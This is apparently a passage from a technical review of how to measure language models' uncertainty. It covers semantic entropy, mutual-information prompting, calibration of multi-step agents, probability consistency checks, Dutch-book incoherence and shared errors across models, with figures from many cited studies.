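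Semantic entropy does worst on questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test made up of such questions, and found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore also records the token probabilities of an answer from the largest group, which can be low even when all the answers agree.

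When a model reasons before it answers, sampling has the advantage of including the variation that the reasoning causes, because each separate call repeats the reasoning. Token probabilities read after the reasoning leave this variation out.

The majority share estimates only how often the model gives that answer. When Radharapu and colleagues tested AI judges, agreement among ten verdicts was less well calibrated than the judges' verbalised confidence on three of the four sets. The share has to be checked against marked answers before anyone uses it as a probability of being right.

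### Why many right answers look like ignorance

Separate calls to the model estimate only the probabilities of its first answer, no matter how many a researcher makes. They can't show how a second answer would depend on the first, and that dependence distinguished the forecaster who was certain the coin was fair from the one who knew nothing about its bias.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two medical questions. Asked which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, a model has only one correct answer, insulin, but several drugs are correct answers when it is asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. A model that spreads its answers evenly over three suitable drugs has a semantic entropy of 1.10, the same as a model that guesses evenly among three hormones.

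Tomov and colleagues compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with a true distribution, p*, and define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence KL(p* ‖ p). This measures how wrong the model's probabilities are, whether or not its predictions show any doubt. When a question has only one right answer, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. If the largest group of answers has a probability of 60%, the right answer has at most 60%, so the divergence is at least 0.51 nats. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error, while low entropy makes a small error likely if the model is seldom confident and wrong.

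When several answers may be right, this guarantee no longer holds. Any distribution p over K answers could be exactly correct, which makes the divergence zero. But the only right answer could also be the one the model gives least often, which has a probability of at most 1/K, so the divergence would be at least ln K. For the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence could be zero or as high as 2.30, and these three probabilities alone don't determine which.

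To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions from how often facts occur together in text. One question asks for a component of the fire triangle, and the counts give heat 35%, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%. The paper reports that existing measures of uncertainty did little better than chance on such questions. But matching these distributions is a stricter target than most users need. A model that always answered "heat" would have infinite error, even though every answer would be correct. When Goloburda and colleagues accepted any correct answer, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 to 0.429, which is still well above chance.

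Answers can also differ because the question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" and argues that sampled answers are a poor guide to such ambiguity. A model that knows the champion in only one sport may give the same name every time, which hides the ambiguity, while one that knows no champions may give many names for a single sport. The paper proposes estimating ambiguity from the question's possible interpretations, before the model answers.

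### Putting an earlier answer into the prompt

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to separate ignorance from a choice among right answers. Their method, iterative prompting, is the one that *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* adapts to programs. It has four steps:

1. Sample answers in separate calls and group them by meaning, giving each group a a probability P(a).
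2. For each group, ask the question again with an answer from that group in the prompt, and compute the probability P(b | a) of each group b.
3. Multiply the two to get the joint probability P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b | a).
4. Compute the mutual information between the two answers.

If P₂(b) is the probability of b as the second answer, averaged over the possible first answers, the mutual information is

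I = Σ P(a, b) × ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P₂(b))].

It is zero if the second answer doesn't depend on the first.

Suppose a model gives answers A and B a probability of 1/2 each, and we then add one of them to the prompt. In one case, both answers are right, and the probabilities stay at 1/2. In the other, only one is right, the model is uncertain which, and it repeats the answer in the prompt 90% of the time.

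| First and second answer | Both right, prompt ignored | One right, prompt followed |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A, B | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B, A | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B, B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Semantic entropy of the first answer | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.37 |

In both cases P(a) × P₂(b) is 0.25 for every pair. The mutual information in the second case is 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. We can distinguish the two cases by their mutual information, but not by sampling answers in separate calls.

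The method assumes that correct answers are independent of one another, so that one correct answer carries no information about which correct answer comes next. The mutual information is then a lower bound on the model's error. If R is any distribution in which the two answers are independent, with R₁ for the first and R₂ for the second, then

KL(P ‖ R) = I + KL(P₁ ‖ R₁) + KL(P₂ ‖ R₂),

where P₁ is the model's distribution for the first answer. The last two terms can't be negative, so the model's joint distribution is at least I away from every independent one, including the true one. The bound works in one direction only. A model that gives the same wrong answer whatever the prompt contains has zero mutual information.

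The second assumption is that the model changes its answer because it treats the earlier one as evidence. A model that copies whatever is in its prompt would score 0.37 in the example even if both answers were right. A model that avoids repetition and switches to the other answer 90% of the time would get the same score, since the formula doesn't distinguish between repeating and switching. In the *B-score* experiments, models spread their answers more widely when they could see their earlier ones, so the wording of the second prompt matters. Copying adds little to the score when the model is nearly certain, because the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the first answer.

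The calculation also covers only the sampled answers, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. It doesn't require the model to be exchangeable, because it compares the second answer with the model's average for second answers, which may differ from that for first answers.

The method did worse than semantic entropy on code. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* sampled five programs for each problem, then asked again with each program in the prompt. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between mutual information and the share of tests passed was −0.22 on easy problems and −0.24 on medium ones, compared with −0.56 and −0.52 for semantic entropy. The authors suggest that the method helped little because the problems were unambiguous. Differences in how the programs behaved were therefore a sign of error, not harmless variation that the method could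 remove. This makes the experiment a weak test of the method's ability to remove such variation, and the models it used are now old.

### Agents that act in many steps

An agent is a model that plans, calls tools and acts on the results over many steps. A user usually wants to know whether the whole run will succeed, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine this.

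Suppose an agent takes ten steps and each one succeeds 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole run succeeds 35% of the time. If the errors always occur together, so that a run goes either entirely right or entirely wrong, it succeeds 90% of the time. If exactly one step fails in every run, it never succeeds. A confidence of 90% at each step is calibrated in all three cases. For two steps, the probability that both succeed is

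P(both succeed) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the steps and Cov is the covariance between their successes. For coin tosses, the same covariance measured what a forecaster didn't know about the bias.

Lin and colleagues ran four models as agents for up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' own confidence did not consistently beat a simple forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all points in a run could also hide overconfidence near the end. For example, if forecasts of 70% come true 80% of the time early in a run and 60% of the time late, they look perfectly calibrated when pooled in equal numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring calibration error separately at several checkpoints.

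Repeated sampling can account for the dependence between steps if each sample is a whole run, as in the sampling-based baselines of *LProp* (2026), which use ten runs each. Early mistakes in a run affect its later steps, so the spread of final results reflects them. If only one step is resampled and the earlier ones are held fixed, the spread doesn't reflect mistakes in those earlier steps. For example, if the agent opened the wrong file at step two, ten samples of step three may all give the same action for that file.

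Repeating whole runs takes a lot of computation, however. Ten runs of 50 steps each take 500 steps, and if 60% of the runs gave the same final result, that share would still have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. If the agent's actions send messages or spend money, the runs also have to take place in a copy of the environment, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

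## Do a model's probabilities for related events fit together?

If a model gives 60% to each of two birth years for the same person, we can tell that at least one of those probabilities is wrong without knowing when the person was born. Researchers call tests for such errors consistency checks. These tests compare a model's answers with one another without needing the correct answer, so they work even for events that haven't happened yet, when nobody can measure calibration.

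The probabilities a model gives to whole sequences of tokens always fit together, because they all come from multiplying the same next-token predictions. But the probabilities it states in answer to separate questions need not agree with each other.

### What coherence requires

In the table, A and B are any two events, such as rain on Saturday and rain on Sunday.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
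| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
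| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

Checks that require an equality are stricter than those that only set limits. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain on Saturday, 0.5 to rain on Sunday, and 0.4 to rain on both days. It passes the conjunction check, which allows any probability from 0.1 to 0.5 for rain on both days. If it also assigns 0.5 to rain on Sunday when told that it rains on Saturday, it fails the conditional check, because the probability of rain on both days should then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, not 0.4.

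The last row resembles the martingale property. Let B be heads on the next toss and A heads on the toss after that. Every coherent forecaster satisfies the row, including the one who expects alternation. But that forecaster fails the martingale test, because the test also requires A and B to be equally likely.

### Answers pulled toward the middle

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half concerned politics, technology and the economy. The models judged the events alone and in combinations such as "A and B" or "A or B". The researchers then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

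P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

They ran each prompt at temperature 0, and five times at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied.

The models made the same systematic errors as people. Sums that add two probabilities and subtract two averaged near zero. The sum above, which adds two and subtracts one, came out too high, and sums that add two more probabilities than they subtract came out even higher. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

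Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. A person who has to judge an event imagines a few cases, counts how often the event occurs in them, and combines the count with a prior centered on 1/2. With N imagined cases and a prior worth β cases on each side, the average answer is

(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β),

where θ is the person's underlying, coherent probability. With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, the average of Laplace's rule applied to eight imagined tosses.

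Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A", and 0.7 for "A or B". The average answers are then 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, and the sum is 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10 instead of zero. The underlying probabilities always cancel out, which leaves one of the added 0.1s. If the sum has two more added terms than subtracted ones, the error is 0.2. With no imagined cases, every answer would be 0.5 and the two errors would be 0.5 and 1.

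The negation check can't detect this bias. The answers average 0.8 for an event and 0.2 for its negation, which correctly add up to 1, but the answers for three events of which exactly one must happen add up to 1.1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) found a similar excess in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Across 160 items with three possible labels each, Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. However, its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" added up to 1.05, so it must also lean toward "yes". Qwen3.8-27B leaned toward "no" when the researchers read its first-token probabilities, rejecting both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

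The evidence that language models do anything like imagining cases is weak. The average answer would also be 0.8θ + 0.1 if there were no prior and each imagined case had a 10% chance of being miscounted. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a theory based on such noise. They also found that repeated answers varied most when their average was near 1/2, as both theories predict, but any answers confined between 0 and 1 can't vary much when their average is near 0 or 1. To connect the theory to language models, they assume that the text of the prompt is exchangeable, which they concede may not strictly hold for tokens.

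### Checks on forecasts

Consistency checks are most useful when the truth can't be checked. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied them to forecasts of events up to 2050. The researchers wrote or collected 380 questions, made 1,220 variants, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reason before answering. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

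| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase (four versions) | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check used forecasts of quantities instead of probabilities. The number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall between 2028 and 2032, and the 100-meter world record can't get slower, but some of the models' forecasts broke these rules.

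GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the first three checks but only somewhat better on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The researchers take this as a sign that complicated checks may remain useful as models get better. But part of the difference between the checks comes from how violations are measured. For negation, a violation of 0.2 means that the two probabilities add up to 0.8 or 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a violation of 0.2.

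*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) puts ten checks on a common scale based on log loss. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 under one wording of the question and 0.4 under another. Replacing both forecasts with 0.555 lowers the total log loss by 0.095, whether or not the event happens. The paper's "arbitrage" measure is the largest such reduction that a coherent set of forecasts can guarantee. It equals the profit a trader could guarantee by moving the forecaster's prices in a market that pays for improvements in log loss.

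For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, the measure is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 1.1, score 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they score 0.057 because log loss gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. A second measure, which the researchers call frequentist, compares the violation with the random error of a forecaster who simulates the world many times and counts how often each event occurs.

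The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on questions from prediction platforms and on questions generated from news articles. All the events were settled after the models' training data ended, so they could also compute Brier scores. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on 58% of the platform questions and the paraphrase check on 56%.

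Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores, but the strength of the relation depended on the check. These are the correlations for the arbitrage measure:

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
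| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A better model may be both more consistent and more accurate at forecasting without one causing the other. Error rates on MMLU, an exam that involves no forecasting, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, only slightly below the correlations for all ten checks. The conditional check had a much stronger correlation on both sets. But the comparison covers a small group of forecasters, and the researchers left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

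Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them consistent. Their program generates a related question, gets the model's forecasts for both questions, and replaces them with the coherent forecasts from the arbitrage calculation. This reduced violations of the check used to make the correction, but it doesn't always remove them. Suppose a question gets 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. Correcting each of the first two against its own paraphrase gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. Results on other checks and Brier scores did not reliably improve.

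Within a single model, an inconsistency can still show where an error is likely. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability and found that their incoherence varied about 4.5-fold. The persistent violations were specific to particular items and indicated that the model's answer was wrong, but they were unrelated to how long the model reasoned.

Very strong systems can be inconsistent too. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change the game, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. In a fifth of 200,000 positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

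### The guaranteed profit from a Dutch book

A model can pass every check on pairs of events and still be incoherent. If it gives each of three candidates a 40% chance of winning an election that only one can win, every pair adds up to 80%, which is possible, but all three add up to 120%. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) therefore test a whole set of events at once. They treat the model's probabilities as prices and look for a Dutch book, a set of bets at those prices that makes a profit whatever happens.

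A bet on an event costs its stated probability and pays 1 if the event occurs. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i occurs under outcome j and 0 otherwise. With a stake of bᵢ on each event, where a negative stake means selling the bet, the measure is

the maximum over b of the minimum over j of Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ),

where the stakes, ignoring their signs, add up to at most 1. Without that limit, anyone who found a Dutch book could multiply the bets and make an unlimited profit. The profit is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent, a result that goes back to de Finetti.

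In one example, the model forecasts a stock's next-day return, divided by its recent standard deviation. It gives a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. At prices equal to these probabilities, a trader buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a unit of the third for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third from one of the first two bets and pays out a third on the third bet. Otherwise no bet pays. In either case, the trader keeps the difference of 0.0111.

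The profit also measures how incoherent the forecasts are. Andrews and Sarkar show that it equals the size of the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities fit together, where an adjustment's size is the largest change to any one probability. Here, raising the first two forecasts by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056, apart from rounding.

### A hundredfold range of incoherence

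The study used 100 stock-days, with two stocks for each of 50 trading days picked between August and December 2025. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model forecast the probability of each event in a separate session, to four decimal places.

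Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which had seemed especially coherent in early trials. The guaranteed profit from betting against its probabilities averaged 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005.

This was the lowest average among 15 models, which also included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994, which was almost a hundred times as large. For that model, making the 14 forecasts coherent would on average require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

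Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. One reason is that daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If the scaled returns followed a standard normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only this would expect a score of about 0.205. The Brier score also squares errors, so small errors barely change it. If the correct probability is 0.50, stating 0.52 adds 0.0004 to the expected score, and stating 0.70 adds 0.04. The guaranteed profit grows in proportion to the errors, so it separates the models more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit and 32 in Brier score.

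Even so, the two measures rank the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have been trained on the actual returns, because their training data extend past the test period. This could have improved their Brier scores but would not have caused incoherence, since a model that had memorized the returns perfectly would be coherent.

Forecasts fitted together less well when the events had more logical connections. Adding 16 questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the average profit a trader could make from GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by 0.0024. Some increase was expected, because each added event gives the trader another bet. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared two kinds of sets, each with eight events. In the connected sets, the probabilities of some joint events had to add up to the probability of an event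 about a single stock or day. In the other sets, no probabilities had to add up in this way. The profit was higher for the connected sets, by 0.0010 with two stocks and 0.0021 with two days.

The measure can be calculated without knowing outcomes, so the researchers could also ask about trading days two, five and ten years away. The average profit rose to between 0.0070 and 0.0080, though part of the increase may be due to the question being longer and more complicated.

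### Sampling noise

Stated probabilities can be inconsistent just because a model's answers vary between runs. If so, averaging repeated answers should remove most of the inconsistency. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five forecasts per question before computing the profit, it fell only modestly. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, even at temperature 1, so there was little noise to remove.

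Other tests also suggest that noise causes only a small part of the inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues sent the same question four times instead of sending four paraphrases, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large violations. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Li and colleagues estimate that this is about five times what its variation between identical requests would produce. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent bias, so in the example with eight imagined cases, the average error is 0.1 however many answers are included.

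### Sensitivity to the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar then changed the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the same 14 events.

| Change | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count these itself, then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Add an irrelevant or emotional remark | Usually higher, up to about tenfold |

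The first two changes concern the same information, but supplying the counts in the prompt gives the model the same numbers in every session. If the model instead has to count 60 returns and then apply its own judgment in each session, its results can differ from one question to the next, which may be why the instructions made the forecasts less coherent.

The researchers tested seven remarks from the person requesting the forecast. Incoherence increased most when the person said "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" or said that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. The forecasts also became significantly less coherent when the person mentioned that their phone battery was at 70% or that they had drunk coffee that morning.

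A remark can influence a forecast without making it incoherent. If optimism about a stock raised the probability of a gain and lowered that of a loss by the same amount, the two would still add up to 1. But a remark that mentions a figure of 70% can raise both probabilities. Suppose a model moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.7. If an event and its negation each had a probability of 0.50, each would now get 0.52. A trader who sold half a unit of each bet would be certain to gain 0.02, ten times the average profit for GPT-OSS-120B without the remark.

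*OptimismBench* (2026) found that adding one positive sentence of context raised the estimates of two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, by 13 to 15 percentage points, and adding a negative one lowered them by 7 to 10. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, mostly followed the rule that two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, breaking it on 0% to 10% of 50 items. They were less consistent in responding to evidence. When the evidence in one direction grew stronger, their estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases.

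In a well-known psychological test, many people wrongly judge that a person is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than just to have the job. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev this test 500 times in its original wording and 500 times in an edited version. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the edited one, so it may have learned the answer to the published test without learning the rule that two events together are never more likely than either one alone.

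### Questions considered in isolation

A model asked about each event in a separate session can't see the probabilities it gave to related events. To test how much this matters, Andrews and Sarkar put several questions in one prompt. The guaranteed profit fell when they asked about an event together with its negation, but rose when they asked about two events with a looser logical connection, so adding questions isn't enough by itself to lower it. When the prompt contained all 14 questions, in random order, the profit fell almost to zero, and rounding could explain most of what was left.

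Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast with forecasts of political, economic and social events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B on 30 groups of related questions. When the models answered the questions in separate chats, their answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered the same questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one group in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but have no common set of beliefs that persists across conversations.

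A model can also write the related question itself. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The rate of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the paraphrase check. The instruction helped the model compare an event with its negation, but it did not cover different wordings of the same question.

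Probabilities that fit together within one prompt aren't necessarily better forecasts, since a model can use arithmetic to make them fit. Andrews and Sarkar also doubt that ordinary users will ask for 14 related probabilities when they want one. For AI systems that work over many conversations, Filbry and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit record of the system's current probabilities that carries over from one to the next and that people can inspect.

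## When does passing a consistency check mislead?

A model's probabilities for an event and its negation can both be wrong even when they add up to 1, whereas a sum of 1.2 shows that at least one is wrong. A check that only compares a model's answers with one another cannot detect an error they all share, and a model can pass even if it has no information about the question. A failed check can also mislead. For example, a model that fails a check for exchangeability may be right if the order of the trials matters.

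### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a model outputs "Sydney" with probability 0.95 when asked for the capital of Australia. Eight separate calls will all return "Sydney" about two thirds of the time, and further calls will make a majority for "Sydney" more certain.

A model can pass a consistency check by repeating the same wrong answer, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked each question once at temperature 0 and 15 times at temperature 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between calls became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

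Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent, which is about chance or worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, because if every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is at its minimum and no correct answer can have a lower one.

Several studies have since measured how often answers that agree are wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six current language models on 1,700 multiple-choice questions from graduate and law exams, each with the options in eight different orders. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and included a smaller test on Claude. Both studies used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions with four options each.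 *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed.

| Source | What counted as agreement | Questions | Agreed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Same choice in all eight orders, six models | Graduate and law exams | 17.8–21.5% |
| Ding | At least 80% of 50 answers, GPT-4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 48% |
| Ding | At least 80% of ten answers, Claude Opus 4.7 | GPQA Diamond, 48 questions | 36% |
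| *Unanimously Wrong* | All eight candidates | Three medical sets | 13.4–22.3% |
| *Unanimously Wrong* | All eight candidates | MedXpertQA, a harder medical set | 79.0% |

In the first of these studies, GPT-6.1-sol gave unanimous answers most often. About 29% of its answers in a single order were wrong, compared with 21.5% of its unanimous answers. Ding's figure for GPT-4.1 is higher, but that model is older and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Ding also suspects that the answer key is wrong for a few of the questions.

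Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which kept the weights the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so a majority vote could go wrong in far fewer cases.

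### Different models, same mistake

Polling several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would match one third of the time. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their errors matched.

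Models without a common origin can also make the same mistake, because one wrong option may seem more plausible than the others. If each of two unrelated models puts 80% of its wrong answers on one option and 10% on each of the other two, they will choose the same option 66% of the time when both are wrong. Shared errors have the same effect on a vote whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

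Other results are more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. The questions had no listed options, so there were more ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was unanimous but wrong on 6 of 198 problems, and the paper counts only four of the six as genuine errors. In one of those four, the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

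The best remedy is to add information that the original answers did not use. Tan and colleagues added a probe that reads the answer through a second model's activations. On self-consistent errors, this raised AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 for probes trained on the same kind of question. *Unanimously Wrong* asked each question again with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones, so most wrong answers survived. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of 746 agreed answers.

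### Coherent forecasts of the wrong outcome

A forecaster who is certain of one false outcome breaks no rule of probability. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. In their test, a forecaster certain that the next day's scaled return will fall below −1 would give each of the 14 events a probability of 0 or 1, and no trader could make a guaranteed profit from these forecasts. But if the scaled returns follow a standard normal distribution, this forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.48, nearly twice the 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

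A forecaster can pass every shuffling and martingale test and still be wrong. Suppose it uses a Beta(50, 50) prior, so it predicts heads with probability (a + heads) / (a + b + tosses), where a = b = 50. It then behaves as if it had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. After nine heads in ten tosses, it predicts 59/110, or 0.536, while Laplace's rule gives 0.833. Predictive resampling would give a standard deviation of about 0.047 for its uncertainty about the coin's bias. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time, the true bias is nearly eight standard deviations from the forecast.

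Whether this prior is a mistake depends on where the coin came from. If a factory makes coins whose biases follow the Beta(50, 50) distribution, 0.536 is the calibrated forecast and 0.833 is far too high. Results from many coins can show whether the prior is right, but reordering the ten tosses can't. More tosses of the same coin also reduce the effect of a mistaken prior. The forecast is 0.70 after 90 heads in 100 tosses, and 0.86 after 900 in 1,000. A prompt with a few dozen outcomes is too short to reduce that effect much.

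Lu treats exchangeability as the clearest case in which forecasts and observed frequencies converge to the same value, provided the forecasts are correct for the process that produces the outcomes.

### Answering 0.5 to everything

A model that gives every event a probability of 0.5 passes the negation check, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It also passes paraphrase, shuffling and martingale tests for two-valued outcomes, because its answer never changes. It even passes the basic conjunction check, which here allows any probability from 0 to 0.5 for "A and B".

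A model that always answers 0.5 fails stricter tests on conjunctions. The probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to the probability of A, but its answers add up to 1 instead of 0.5. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, this model would give each of the four return ranges a probability of 0.5. A trader could sell a quarter of a unit of each bet for a total of 0.5 and pay out 0.25 whatever happened. The guaranteed profit of 0.25 is higher than the average for any of the 15 models they tested.

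A model that always gives a probability of 0.5 is calibrated if half of the events occur. Xia and colleagues simulated questions that a model answers correctly half the time on average, and gave every answer a confidence of 0.5. The calibration error was zero, and confidence was perfectly stable across answers with the same meaning. But the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and confidence didn't change when the meaning of the answer did. A test therefore needs to include cases where the probability should change as well as cases where it should stay the same.

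### When the format makes the numbers add up

Suppose a model, asked in separate sessions, gives the four return ranges probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2. When it is given all four questions together, it can divide each number by 1.2 and pass the test. The rescaled numbers may be no more accurate, and its answers in separate sessions would still add up to 1.2.

The near-perfect coherence that Andrews and Sarkar found when they asked all 14 questions in one prompt is therefore weak evidence that answers given in separate sessions would be coherent. Their main test used separate sessions because, in practice, questions come from different users who share no context. Leaving one event out of the prompt and asking about it in a new session can test whether a model's coherence extends beyond a single prompt.

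Sometimes a model passes a consistency check because the scoring guarantees it. When researchers rescale the probabilities of "True" and "False" after a single statement, the two always add up to 1, whatever the model predicted. Testing whether the model is consistent under negation requires a second prompt that contains the opposite statement.

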